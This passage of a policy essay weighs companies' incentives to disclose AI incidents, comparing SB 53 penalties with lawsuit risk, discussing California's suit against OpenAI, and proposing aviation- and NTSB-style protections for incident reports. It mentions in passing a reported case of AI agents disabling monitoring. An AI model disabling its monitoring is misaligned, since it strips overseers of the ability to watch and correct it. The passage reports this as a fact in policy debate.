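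**Fear of liability can discourage disclosure.** Suppose a company discovers a break-in that nobody else has noticed. Reporting it might lead to $10 million in lawsuits. SB 53's maximum penalty for not reporting is $1 million, so with a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $100,000. A company that considered only these amounts would keep quiet. This temptation can arise in practice, since two of the companies in Anthropic's incidents had noticed nothing.

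California's suit gives companies conflicting incentives about disclosure. Bonta uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including a report that its agents had disabled monitoring, which might lead a cautious lawyer to advise publishing less. But he also faults OpenAI for the gap between the incidents it admitted privately and those it made public, so withholding incidents is also risky.

Aviation has a workable compromise. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to the confidential scheme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation was a crime or led to an accident. The EU's Code of Practice gives AI companies some protection by not treating an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing. Lawmakers could go further and bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence, as American law does with the NTSB's crash reports. Reporting would then carry less legal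 risk for the company, and victims could still sue using server logs and staff testimony, which would reduce the benefit of hiding an incident.
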